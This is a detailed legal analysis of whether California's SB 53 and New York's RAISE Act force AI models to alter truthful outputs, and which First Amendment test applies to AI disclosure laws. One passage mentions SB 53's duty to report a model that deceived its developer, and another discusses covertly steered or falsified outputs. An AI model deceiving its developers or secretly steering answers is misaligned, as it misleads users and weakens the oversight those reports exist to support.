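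The FTC does not consider ordinary errors, or "hallucinations", deceptive in themselves, though a company could still mislead people about how often they happen. It accepts that AI systems often pursue more than one objective and that consumers often expect this. In a footnote that the ACLU (2026) quotes, the FTC also accepts that reasonable consumers would not expect a system to produce content "clearly and unequivocally not protected by the First Amendment". It exempts limits that companies impose for cybersecurity in the same footnote.

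The last step in the FTC's argument is implied preemption, which it relies on because the FTC Act does not expressly displace state law. It reasons that a state law requiring an AI company to deceive its customers "obviously conflicts" with a federal law against deceiving them. If Colorado's law makes a developer steer its model, and undisclosed steering is deception, federal law displaces it to that extent.

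The statement was still a proposal on 19 August 2026, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The Federal Register lists it as a "proposed policy statement" with no effective date. The FTC may revise it in response to the comments it received by 31 July, so anyone relying on the wording should first check for a final version.

The FTC's statement would not bind the Secretary of Commerce, whether in draft or final form. The FTC considers whether a company has misled its users, so disclosure can solve the problem. Under Section 4 of the order, the Secretary must decide whether a state law requires a model to alter truthful outputs, and disclosing an alteration does not change the answer. The Secretary could therefore accept everything in the FTC's statement and still put a law in the category, even if every affected company discloses its alterations.

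The FTC's statement offers little evidence against SB 53. ICLE, a law and economics research center that generally favors uniform federal AI policy, notes that the FTC quotes a White House fact sheet on this point. The fact sheet says California and Colorado "are considering requiring AI companies to censor outputs" and to insert left-wing ideology. This describes proposals, but SB 53 had already been in force for six months by July. ICLE also notes that the FTC does not analyze the state laws it has in mind.

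### Can the FTC preempt state law this way?

EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) accuses the FTC of trying to do by policy statement what Congress declined to do by statute. The joint comment from Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF supports this objection by arguing that the FTC Act distinguishes general statements of policy from rules that define unlawful practices, and that a policy statement cannot impose duties or displace state law.

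The three groups cite a close precedent, in which the Federal Communications Commission published a policy statement on internet freedoms in 2005 and later tried to enforce it against Comcast for interfering with file-sharing traffic. The commission lost in the federal appeals court in Washington in 2010 because policy statements "are not delegations of regulatory authority". The groups also examine *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline Co.* (1988), the only case the FTC cites in its discussion of preemption. In that case, the Natural Gas Act, which gave a federal agency comprehensive control of interstate wholesale gas rates, preempted a Michigan law. The FTC Act gives the FTC no such control over the design of AI systems.

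The best reply is that the FTC Act already has legal force, so the FTC's statement does not need it. Because Congress passed the act, this argument has a firmer basis than a President's policy preference. A state law that actually required companies to deceive their customers would conflict with the act even if the FTC had published nothing.

This seems right, but the FTC still has to find such a law, and Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF argue that it has not identified one. ICLE, though sympathetic to federal uniformity, knows of no relevant state AI law that a company cannot follow while also complying with the FTC Act. Disclosure lets a company comply with both. As Sayyed argues, it can adjust its system to satisfy Colorado and then tell customers what it has done.

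The FTC could fall back on obstacle preemption, which applies when a state law obstructs a federal purpose. It could argue, as Arnold & Porter suggest, that state pressure makes hidden distortion more likely because developers may find the resulting changes hard to disclose fully. This is a better argument than impossibility, but the FTC would still have to show that the inconvenience of writing a good disclosure amounts to a conflict with federal law, and Sayyed rejects that step.

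EPIC also disputes the FTC's account of what people expect. It argues that reasonable consumers expect companies to obey the law, including laws against discrimination, so a company that adjusts its model to comply does not surprise them. It cites a poll in which 75 percent of respondents favored making companies prove that the AI they use for decisions about jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate. The poll has the same weakness as the FTC's 90 percent figure, because it measures what people want companies to do rather than what they think companies are doing.

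### Accurate compared with what?

For section 4, a more damaging objection is that the FTC has no clear idea of what counts as accurate. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026), a submission by a technology policy think tank, quotes the FTC's concession that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw".

One technical difficulty is that no untouched, truthful version of a model exists to compare with the finished product. After its initial training, a language model has learned statistical patterns in text but is not yet much use for answering questions. In a second stage, called post-training, developers teach it to hold a conversation and follow instructions, often by having people rate its answers. The joint commenters argue that developers cannot get through this stage without making choices.

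Many questions also lack a single correct answer. ZwillGen asked three leading chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century. All three listed Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but ChatGPT added Albert Einstein, while Claude and Gemini added Henry Ford. None of these answers is wrong, and a law that made ChatGPT switch to Ford would not make it less truthful.

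This counts heavily against the baseline reading of the truthful-outputs category, which treats whatever a model produced before an adjustment as truthful. If every output already reflects a developer's adjustments, a reviewer has no principled way to pick the baseline. If the reviewer used the model as it stood just before the state law took effect, the word "truthful" would add nothing, because the category would cover any change.

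The FTC can fairly reply that a standard may be vague in some cases and still be clear in others. If a user asks for the date of a battle and the developer has deliberately trained the model to give the wrong one, the problem is clear without a theory of bias. Sayyed agrees that accuracy is a meaningful benchmark for factual questions and would confine the FTC's theory to claims that someone can verify. That narrower theory survives the vagueness objection and roughly matches the accuracy reading of section 4.

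### Would the FTC be policing speech?

The First Amendment objection is that the FTC would have to judge the content of AI outputs. The joint commenters compare the policy to an agency announcing that newspapers have implicitly promised to report the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editorial practices or print a prominent disclaimer. They also object that the FTC's examples of bad steering come from one side of politics. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court held that the government may not "un-bias" private expression to suit its own view of the right balance.

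The FTC has declined to take similar action before. In 2004, it received a petition to investigate Fox News over the slogan "Fair and Balanced". Its chairman, Timothy Muris, declined because he saw "no way to evaluate this petition without evaluating the content of the news", as Szóka and colleagues recount.

Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to answer that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect, rather than editorial judgment. That is a good answer if a company advertises a model as free of political tuning and then tunes it politically. It is much weaker if the FTC infers a promise from slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner".

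The constitutional objection to the FTC's enforcement plan matters less for the Commerce evaluation than the argument about accuracy does. The Secretary can name a state law without penalizing any developer for what its model produces, and a constitutional defect in the FTC's plan would not determine whether SB 53 fits section 4.

### Four questions for each duty

The wording of section 4 and the dispute over the FTC's statement suggest a test with four parts. A duty belongs in the truthful-outputs category only if the answer to every question is yes:

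1. Does the state command something, as opposed to encouraging it or leaving it to the company?
2. Is the command directed at what a model produces, either expressly or because the company has no other way to comply?
3. Does compliance change the output?
4. Does the change take the output away from something true?

Most of the duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not require models to alter truthful outputs, because a developer could meet them without changing the model. Publishing a safety framework, reporting on a new model, summarizing internal risks, reporting incidents, registering owners and protecting whistleblowers all concern a company's documents, filings or staff. EPIC groups SB 53 with other state transparency laws, and Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF argue that transparency rules only make AI companies provide additional, accurate information.

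SB 53 requires a developer to tell California if its model deceived it in a way that increased catastrophic risk, but does not require the developer to change the model in response. Embarrassment over the report might still lead the developer to do so, presumably by trying to train the deception away. But training a model to deceive its developer less would hardly make its outputs less truthful.

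The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk is a slightly harder case. It applies to the developer's statements, which normally wouldn't include a chatbot's answers. But suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a user that its maker has tested whether it helps with biological weapons, and a court treats that answer as the company's own statement. The law would then require the company to change the model's output, but the change would replace a false answer with a true one. A reviewer could put the ban in this category only by applying the baseline reading so strictly that the original false answer counted as "truthful".

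That leaves the duty to follow the framework.

### The case for a fit: promises that become law

Suppose a large frontier developer writes in its framework that any model capable of helping with a biological weapon will run behind a classifier, a second program that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Before SB 53, the company could switch the classifier off whenever it liked. Now it risks a penalty if it does so while the framework still promises the classifier, so state law helps keep in place a filter that the company chose to adopt.

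A reviewer who favors listing SB 53 could add that the company had little choice about making a promise of this kind. The framework has to cover what the developer does to reduce catastrophic risk, and refusals and filters are among the most obvious measures for a chatbot that anyone can use. A developer could publish a framework that omits them, but it would look reckless, and few companies would want to explain the omission to customers or journalists. On this view, California and New York control outputs indirectly by making companies write rules for their models and then enforcing those rules.

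But the company decides what goes into the framework. It could rely on other measures, such as vetting customers, monitoring accounts for suspicious patterns, or releasing its most capable models only to selected laboratories. Neither statute lets the state reject this choice. So filtering is not the only way to comply, and that should be enough to exclude the duty on the second question.

If the company decides that the classifier blocks too many legitimate biology questions, it can also loosen the classifier and publish a revised framework. Publicly disclosing the change and the reasons for it is a burden, but it does not dictate what the model produces.

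The duty to follow a framework also closely resembles the law the FTC wants to enforce. Under the FTC Act, a company that advertises a content filter and secretly removes it may have deceived its customers. The act requires companies to tell the truth about their products, not to include filters, so a company can comply by changing either the product or the claim. The duty to follow a framework works in much the same way. If it makes models alter truthful outputs, so does the FTC Act whenever a company advertises a safety feature, and it is hard to believe the order's drafters meant that.

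The disagreement is over how much practical pressure amounts to a requirement. If any legal pressure to keep a filter is enough, the duty fits the category, but so would negligence law, since a company that fears lawsuits over dangerous advice also has a reason to restrict its model. The more natural meaning of "require" excludes both.

### A refused answer and a hiring score

Two examples show how much depends on who chooses the objective.

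In the first, a user asks a frontier model for laboratory steps that would make a flu virus spread more easily between people. The model could produce an accurate protocol. The developer promises in its framework to block such answers, and a classifier replaces the protocol with a message that the service cannot help.

The answer to the first question is a qualified yes, because the state requires the company to keep its promise. The answer to the second is no, because that requirement affects the model's output only because the company chose to promise a filter. The answer to the third is yes, because the user would have seen a protocol without the filter.

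The accuracy and baseline readings give different answers to the fourth question. On the accuracy reading, the model has withheld a truth but not replaced it with a falsehood, so the refusal leaves the user with no mistaken belief about virology. On the baseline reading, the protocol was the truthful output and the refusal altered it. A reviewer could defend the baseline reading as ordinary English, because replacing an answer with a refusal does change the output. But under that reading, a state law against helping people make bombs would also force models to alter truthful outputs, as long as the instructions are correct.

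The FTC's exemptions do not fully settle the matter. Accurate scientific information often has First Amendment protection, even when it is dangerous, so a virology protocol may not be "clearly and unequivocally" unprotected. Sayyed criticizes the FTC for exempting safety refusals without explaining why. He argues that, formally, a refusal under a safety policy the company never disclosed diverts a user from what she wanted just as a hidden equity goal does. He thinks both need disclosure or neither does, unless there is evidence that consumers expect one and not the other.

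But the user can see the refusal in this example, and the company has published its policy in the framework. ZwillGen adds that current models are uniformly designed not to supply dangerous information and assumes that consumers expect this to continue. Even under the FTC's broad theory, an open refusal looks like a poor example of deception.

The case would be harder if the system secretly gave the user a protocol with wrong steps, or claimed that no such method exists. Those outputs would be false, and if the company had promised such tactics in its framework, its duty to follow the framework would help keep them in place. A reviewer who found such a framework would have a real argument on the fourth question. The second question would still be an obstacle, because an open refusal would protect the public just as well and neither state requires false outputs.

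Suppose a Colorado retailer uses a model to predict which job applicants will stay at least a year. In the retailer's past records, employees with disabilities left sooner on average, so the model gives applicants with disabilities lower scores. To comply with the original Colorado act, which required reasonable care to prevent unlawful discrimination, the model's developer reweights its inputs until the scores of applicants with and without disabilities are closer together.

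Here the state chose the objective, and the developer could not drop it by editing a document. The reweighting plainly changes the model's output. Because the scores cause the unequal impact, the state's command bears much more directly on that output than anything in SB 53 does, although better testing or a change in how the retailer uses the scores might sometimes have been enough to comply.

Changing the scores makes them less accurate if the old ones were better at predicting who would stay, and Trump seems to have had this kind of case in mind. "Truthful" is still an awkward word here, because a score is a forecast about one person, and a recommendation to hire someone is neither true nor false.

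If the old scores reflected something irrelevant, the adjustment makes the model more accurate. The ACLU cites a LinkedIn algorithm that promoted men over women because men hunted for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. ZwillGen makes the same point about early facial recognition systems, which were trained mostly on white men's faces and worked worse for everyone else until developers improved the training data. A rule against unequal performance would have pushed developers to make those systems more accurate.

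The ACLU also argues that hiring discrimination is conduct, which states may regulate, rather than speech. This is a strong defense of Colorado's law against a First Amendment challenge, but it does not address the complaint in section 4, because even a valid law can fall in the truthful-outputs category.

The original Colorado act could plausibly have fit the category, at least for some accurate predictions. Its replacement fits less well because most of the remaining pressure to adjust scores comes from older discrimination law. SB 53 and the current RAISE Act fit even less well.

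### New York's abandoned deployment bar

The B version of the RAISE Act would have been harder to judge, because it barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Under that text, the developer in the flu example could not have solved its problem by rewriting its safety document, because the statute set the standard and a court could have found the remaining risk unreasonable. The answer to the first question would clearly have been yes.

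The second question would have been difficult. The bar applied to releasing a model and did not mention outputs, so a developer could have complied by keeping the model in-house or offering it only to vetted laboratories. But a company that wanted to sell a highly capable model to the general public would probably have needed some control over its answers about pathogens, so for that company the bar might have worked as an output rule in practice. A reviewer would have had to decide whether withholding the model counts as another way to comply. Saying that it does seems rather formal when the company's business is releasing models.

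The answer to the fourth question would have been the same under the earlier B version of the law. The developer could have complied through honest refusals, and the prohibition did not require any false statement. The B version would therefore have fallen outside the category on the accuracy reading, but inside it on the baseline reading if the reviewer accepted that filters were the only realistic way to comply.

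The difference could have mattered because Commerce's deadline fell on 11 March 2026, 16 days before New York's amendments became law. Had Commerce published its evaluation on time, it would have had to classify the B version. The issue could also return under the current text if New York's new office tried to require a particular filter by regulation. The first two questions would then have to be answered again, and the classification would depend on the disputed question of whether a refusal alters a truthful output.

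## Which First Amendment test applies to a disclosure law

The First Amendment limits a state's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. Courts use three main tests for laws that compel speech. These laws rarely survive strict scrutiny, sometimes survive intermediate scrutiny and usually survive Zauderer review, so the choice of test tends to decide the case.

California's AB 587 shows how much can depend on the choice of test. It required large social media platforms to report to the state on how they moderate content such as hate speech and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2023), a trial judge in the Eastern District of California applied Zauderer review and refused to block the law. On appeal, in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to the same reports and found the requirement probably unconstitutional.

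A reviewer applying the compelled-disclosure category has to make the same choice, because the only sensible way to decide whether a duty would violate the Constitution is to predict what a court would hold. Below the Supreme Court, the most important precedents for SB 53 come from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, and those for the RAISE Act come from the Second Circuit, which covers New York.

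### What the state must show

| Test | When courts generally use it | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law compels noncommercial speech | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to achieve it |
| Intermediate scrutiny (the *Central Hudson* test) | The law regulates commercial speech that is lawful and not misleading | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without going much further than necessary |
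| Zauderer review | The law compels a factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosure | A reasonable link to a legitimate interest, without an unjustified or undue burden |

The right not to speak goes back to *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), in which the Supreme Court held that public schools could not make children salute the flag. The right also covers statements of fact. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Court struck down a North Carolina rule that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of the money they had collected reached charities. The figures were true, but the fundraisers had to include them in a charitable appeal, which is fully protected speech. A company can therefore object to a disclosure law even if everything it has to disclose is accurate.

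Courts apply strict scrutiny by default to laws that depend on the content of speech. In October 2026, for example, the Ninth Circuit in *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* upheld an injunction against a California law that protected employees who skipped meetings about their employer's religious or political opinions. The court applied strict scrutiny because the law covered only those two topics, and California could not justify the law under that test.

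Commercial speech gets less protection. Its core is speech that only proposes a commercial transaction, such as advertising. The usual test comes from *Central Hudson* (1980), in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban by New York's utility regulator on advertisements that promoted the use of electricity. The Court accepted that the ban advanced a substantial interest in saving energy, but found that it restricted more speech than necessary because it also covered advertisements for efficient appliances. The Court later explained that a law must reasonably fit its purpose but need not be the least restrictive one possible.

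Zauderer review is named after Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients injured by a contraceptive device would owe no legal fees if they lost. Ohio disciplined him, partly because his ad did not mention that losing clients could still owe court costs. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld that part of the discipline. The Court reasoned that an advertiser has very little interest in withholding "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of a service, and that customers benefit from having it.

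A disclosure can still be too burdensome under Zauderer review. The Eastern District of California quoted the usual standard, which is whether the disclosure "effectively rules out" the speech it accompanies. A health warning that fills half an advertisement might do that. The standard is awkward to apply to a report that a company publishes as a separate document, because the report accompanies no other speech.

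### *NIFLA v. Becerra* and the limits of Zauderer review

The main Supreme Court case on these limits is *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). NIFLA, the National Institute of Family and Life Advocates, represents pregnancy centers that oppose abortion. California required licensed centers to post a notice saying that the state offered free or low-cost family planning, prenatal care and abortion, and giving a telephone number. Unlicensed centers had to disclose on site and in their advertising that they had no medical license.

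The Court held 5–4 that both notices were probably unconstitutional. It refused to apply Zauderer review to the licensed centers' notice because the notice described the state's services rather than the centers' own, and because abortion is a controversial topic. That notice failed even intermediate scrutiny, since California could have informed women through its own publicity campaign.

The unlicensed centers' notice was about the centers themselves. The Court did not decide whether Zauderer review applied, because the notice would have failed it anyway. California had shown only a hypothetical harm. The burden was also heavy, because a center with a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have had to surround those two words with a 29-word statement in as many as 13 languages. But the majority said it did not question long-accepted health and safety warnings, or factual and uncontroversial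 disclosures about commercial products.

How much *NIFLA* limits other disclosure laws depends on what makes a statement controversial. In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), the Ninth Circuit upheld a notice telling phone buyers that carrying a phone in certain ways could expose them to more radio waves than federal guidelines allow. It held that a factual statement does not become controversial just because it relates to a controversial subject. In its view, the notice in *NIFLA* was controversial because it made the centers promote something they existed to oppose.

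Scientific disagreement can also make a statement controversial. The Ninth Circuit's *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023) concerned a warning that the weedkiller glyphosate was known to cause cancer. An international agency had classified it as probably carcinogenic, but the US Environmental Protection Agency and other regulators disagreed. The court declined to apply Zauderer review and held that the warning failed intermediate scrutiny.

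### The Ninth Circuit's cases on company reports

*X Corp. v. Bonta* is the hardest of these cases for a state to overcome. California's AB 587 required platforms to report to the Attorney General twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and on what they did about each. The Attorney General then published the reports. California argued that the law simply required platforms to tell consumers about their product.

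The Ninth Circuit disagreed. In a passage quoted by AEI, a Washington think tank, it objected that a company had to "recast its content-moderation practices in language prescribed by the State". The court thought this made the company take a position on how to handle contentious speech, even if the report only described existing policies. Calling the law a transparency measure did not make the subject of the compelled speech commercial. The requirement probably failed strict scrutiny because California could have informed users in less intrusive ways, such as asking companies whether they moderated a category of content without making them define it. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce these provisions.

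In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), decided a few weeks before *X Corp.*, a trade association for internet companies challenged the risk assessments required by California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act. Before launching an online service that children were likely to use, a business had to assess whether the service might expose children to harmful content. The business then had to plan how to reduce the risk and give the assessment to the Attorney General on request. The act kept the assessments confidential.

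The Ninth Circuit again applied strict scrutiny and upheld the injunction against the assessments. Companies had to give an opinion on which lawful content might harm children and then restrict that content, which the court thought made them censors for the state. But the court also suggested that requiring companies to measure and report other kinds of risk might not be a problem. This distinction between reports about disfavored speech and risk reports in general is important for SB 53.

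Oregon won the next case, *Pharmaceutical Research & Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). The state requires drug manufacturers to report price information to a state agency, which publishes much of it. The Ninth Circuit held that these reports were commercial speech and that the requirement survived intermediate scrutiny. Under *Stolfi*, a disclosure can be commercial without proposing a sale, as long as it gives parties to "actual or potential" transactions information about those transactions. Most drug prices directly affect a transaction, so it can still be disputed whether reports less closely connected to buying and selling are commercial speech.

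*Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, decided on 9 November 2026, is about that looser connection and concerns two California climate laws, SB 253 and SB 261. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. Scope 1 emissions come from sources the company owns or controls, Scope 2 from the energy it buys, and Scope 3 from suppliers, customers and other third parties. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to report every two years on their financial risks from climate change. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports the opinion's estimates that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675.

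The trial judge had treated both laws as regulations of commercial speech and blocked neither. The Ninth Circuit panel, which was divided, treated the different reports separately:

| Report | Kind of speech | Test | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 and 2 emissions | Commercial: facts about the company's own operations that matter to investors | Intermediate scrutiny | Constitutional |
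| Scope 3 emissions | Noncommercial: too remote from the company's own operations and transactions | Strict scrutiny | Unconstitutional |
| Climate-related financial risk | Noncommercial: predictions and value judgments on a contested subject | Strict scrutiny | Unconstitutional |

For Scope 1 and 2 reporting, the court accepted California's interests in informing investors and reducing emissions. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) notes that the court credited studies in which mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7 to 8 percent. The court also stressed that companies did not have to accept blame for their emissions or endorse the state's climate policy. But it rejected California's third interest, preventing misleading speech, because the evidence did not show that companies discussing climate change routinely misled people. States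 apparently need evidence for each interest they rely on, even under intermediate scrutiny.

Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains why the other reports failed. To report Scope 3 emissions, a company would have to collect data from others or estimate it from industry averages. The court thought neither method was accurate enough to justify the burden. Under SB 261, companies would have to predict future legislation, litigation and damage to their reputations, and judge how climate change should affect their strategy. The court thought California could instead encourage voluntary disclosure or regulate emissions directly.

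*Sanchez* makes *X Corp.* look less like a special rule for social media. A company's report about its own business can be noncommercial speech if the law requires it to include enough prediction or opinion. The court's reasoning has a weak point, because investors often care more about forecasts than historical data, and a forecast can affect a transaction as much as a fact can. The court also gave weight to the political controversy over climate change, so it is unclear how it would classify a technical prediction about a less contested subject.

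The decision concerns only a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law while a lawsuit continues. The trial court must still decide the merits and whether the Scope 3 requirement can be separated from the rest of SB 253. If it cannot, the court may block the Scope 1 and 2 requirements too. Companies' first Scope 1 and 2 reports were due the day after the ruling. SB 261 has been on hold since November 2025. WilmerHale put the usual deadline for asking the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case at around 23 November and considered Supreme Court review possible.

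### The Second Circuit and New York's pricing notices

The Second Circuit has generally been more willing to use Zauderer review. In *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. Sorrell* (2001), it upheld a Vermont law that required labels on lamps containing mercury. The court held that Zauderer review could apply even though Vermont wanted to protect health and the environment rather than correct misleading advertisements. It took the same approach in 2009 when it upheld New York City's rule that chain restaurants post calorie counts on their menus.

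In New York, an interest in transparency for its own sake may not be enough to justify a disclosure law. In *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, blocked a Vermont requirement to label milk from cows treated with a growth hormone because the state relied only on consumers' curiosity. The court has since limited *Amestoy* to cases in which the state has no reason beyond that curiosity.

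*National Retail Federation v. James* (2025) applied Zauderer review to a New York law on algorithmic pricing. The law requires many sellers that use personal data to set individual prices to display a notice saying that an algorithm set the price using the customer's data. The federation, a retailers' trade group, argued that the notice was misleading and would make an ordinary practice look sinister, even when the practice led to discounts. Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the case. He considered the notice factual and uncontroversial. A seller's fear that customers will dislike a true statement does not make the statement controversial. He also found the notice reasonably related to the state's interest in informing consumers.

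The case helps New York, but it is a trial court ruling that does not bind other judges. The notice was also only a single sentence, shown next to a price, about something the seller had already done. The ruling therefore gives little guidance on a law that requires a company to write a risk report of several pages about what might happen.

New York's closest equivalent to *X Corp.* is *Volokh v. James*, a challenge to a law about social media sites' policies on "hateful conduct". In 2025, before deciding the First Amendment question, the Second Circuit asked the state's highest court to interpret the law. The First Amendment question depended partly on whether a site had to adopt the state's definition of hateful conduct or could just describe its own policy. So the Second Circuit, like the Ninth, distinguishes between describing a company's practices and speaking in the state's terms.

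### *xAI v. Bonta*: the closest precedent

The closest existing case to a First Amendment challenge to SB 53 concerns AB 2013, another California AI transparency law. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of the data used to develop those systems. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since 2022.

*California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces the twelve topics the summary must address. Developers must give the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, the dates of collection and first use, and whether they include copyrighted material or personal information. They must also explain how the datasets further the system's purpose and whether they cleaned or modified the data.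 Most of this is historical fact, although describing a dataset's purpose takes some interpretation.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued on 29 December 2025. Along with a claim about trade secrets, it argued that AB 2013 compels speech in violation of the First Amendment. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, analyzed its three main theories:

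- The law discriminates by content because it exempts some systems, such as those used only for security, aircraft operation or national defense. Sokhansanj thinks this is weak, because an exemption based on a system's purpose does not obviously favor any message.
- The law is partly about bias in AI, a politically controversial subject, so it should fall outside Zauderer review as in *NIFLA*. But developers do not have to report on bias or on what they do about it.
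- Courts should confine Zauderer review to disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising or, failing that, to speech that proposes a transaction.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. He first found that the speech was probably commercial, because the summaries help people choose between competing AI models. A user might want to know, for example, whether a developer trained a model on medical data relevant to their needs. xAI argued that California was trying to influence its models' viewpoints by exposing their data, but Bernal found nothing in the statute to support this. The quotation about biased data that xAI relied on came from a labor federation that supported the bill, not from a legislator.

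Bernal then had to choose between *Zauderer* review and intermediate scrutiny under *Central Hudson*. He was inclined to think the disclosures were factual and uncontroversial, but he noted that the Supreme Court had seldom used *Zauderer* review except for misleading advertising, so he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test.

Bernal still found California's defense of the law sufficient. He thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) also quotes his complaint about xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals". He accepted that better evidence might show that the summaries have little value to consumers, or that the law goes further than necessary. But xAI had shown only a "distinct possibility" of winning, not that it was likely to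 win.

The decision is a useful precedent for California, but a limited one, because a trial judge made it at an early stage with little evidence about what AB 2013 requires in practice. According to Sokhansanj, OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted fairly general summaries. If such summaries satisfy AB 2013, the burden on xAI is light, but they may also be of little use to consumers, which would weaken California's case under intermediate scrutiny.

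xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In its opening brief, reported by Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, it called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom". California replied in July that the summaries were "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reported. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which introduces the free-speech organization's brief, says the public needs more information about AI systems to make decisions as both consumers and citizens. The second half of that argument could hurt California, because information for citizens is harder to describe as commercial.

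xAI argued its case before the Ninth Circuit on 18 November, and the court had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The judges will have to consider *Sanchez*, which was published nine days before the hearing. *Sanchez* seems to help California, since AB 2013 mostly concerns facts about a company's own product. xAI's best answer is that the Scope 1 and 2 emissions figures mattered to investors, whereas the value of a vague dataset summary to customers is unproven.

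Sokhansanj thinks that narrowing Zauderer review, as xAI wants on appeal, would call SB 53 and the RAISE Act into question, along with many financial, environmental and safety disclosures. Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, warns that the case could invalidate or "defang" transparency laws across the country. These warnings seem a little strong, because Bernal ruled for California without relying on Zauderer review, and the Ninth Circuit did the same for the states in *Stolfi* and part of *Sanchez*. A ruling that AB 2013 compels noncommercial speech would do far more damage than narrowing Zauderer review, because it would trigger strict scrutiny.

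### Facial challenges after *Moody v. NetChoice*

A company can challenge a law as applied to its own circumstances, or it can bring a facial challenge to the law as a whole. A facial challenge would help the industry more if it succeeded, but it is harder to win. In a First Amendment facial challenge, the challenger must show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones.

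In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court required lower courts to make this comparison. Florida and Texas had restricted how social media platforms moderate content, and trade associations challenged both laws on their face. The parties and the lower courts had focused on the main feeds of sites such as Facebook and YouTube, but the laws might also have covered direct messages, online marketplaces and payment services. The Supreme Court sent both cases back and told the lower courts to determine everything each law covered, decide which applications were unconstitutional, and weigh those against the rest.

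The laws also required platforms to explain individual moderation decisions. The Court, citing *Zauderer*, told the lower courts to ask whether these explanations would unduly burden expression. States can use this to argue that *Zauderer* review extends beyond advertising, though the Court did not explain how far.

A standard reporting duty is easier to challenge on its face than a rule about conduct, because its applications vary less. The Ninth Circuit allowed the facial challenge in *X Corp.* because the reports raised the same First Amendment issues for every social media company. It treated the risk assessments in *NetChoice v. Bonta* similarly, but sent other parts of that law back for the fuller analysis that *Moody* requires. If a law requires several kinds of information, a court may have to examine each one, as in *Sanchez*.

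When the facts vary more, a challenge can fail, as the litigation over California's SB 976, which restricts personalized feeds for minors, shows. The Ninth Circuit rejected NetChoice's challenge to the feed restrictions in 2025, largely because whether a feed is expressive depends on how the particular platform works. Meta, TikTok and Google then sued separately. Davila (2026) denied preliminary injunctions to all three in *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Bonta* in August 2026.

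xAI also chose an as-applied challenge to AB 2013. It therefore had to show how the law affected xAI itself. When it asked whether developers must report on systems they license from others, Bernal declined to decide, because xAI had not shown that it had any such systems. An as-applied challenger can avoid *Moody*'s survey of every application but needs specific evidence about its own products.

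### Choosing the test, step by step

The first question is whether the disclosure duty compels speech. Producing and sharing information, even dry facts, normally counts as speech. But the Supreme Court treats some compelled statements as incidental to a rule about conduct. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), for example, law schools that helped other employers recruit had to send similar scheduling messages for military recruiters, and the Court found no First Amendment violation.

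If the duty compels speech, the test depends on whether that speech is commercial. The Ninth Circuit applies strict scrutiny to compelled noncommercial speech, even if the state requires only factual information. Other courts have been more lenient toward states. In 2022, the Eleventh Circuit applied *Zauderer* review to most of Florida's disclosure rules for social media platforms and found those rules likely valid. The Supreme Court vacated that judgment in *Moody* without deciding whether the Eleventh Circuit was right about the disclosure rules.

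What counts as commercial speech is also disputed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Reply ISO Motion for Injunction Pending Appeal* (2025) argued that neither climate law compels commercial speech, even under the *Stolfi* definition. The *Sanchez* panel agreed about SB 261 and Scope 3 emissions but not about a company's own emissions. One report can contain both commercial and noncommercial speech, so a reviewer should classify each required item separately.

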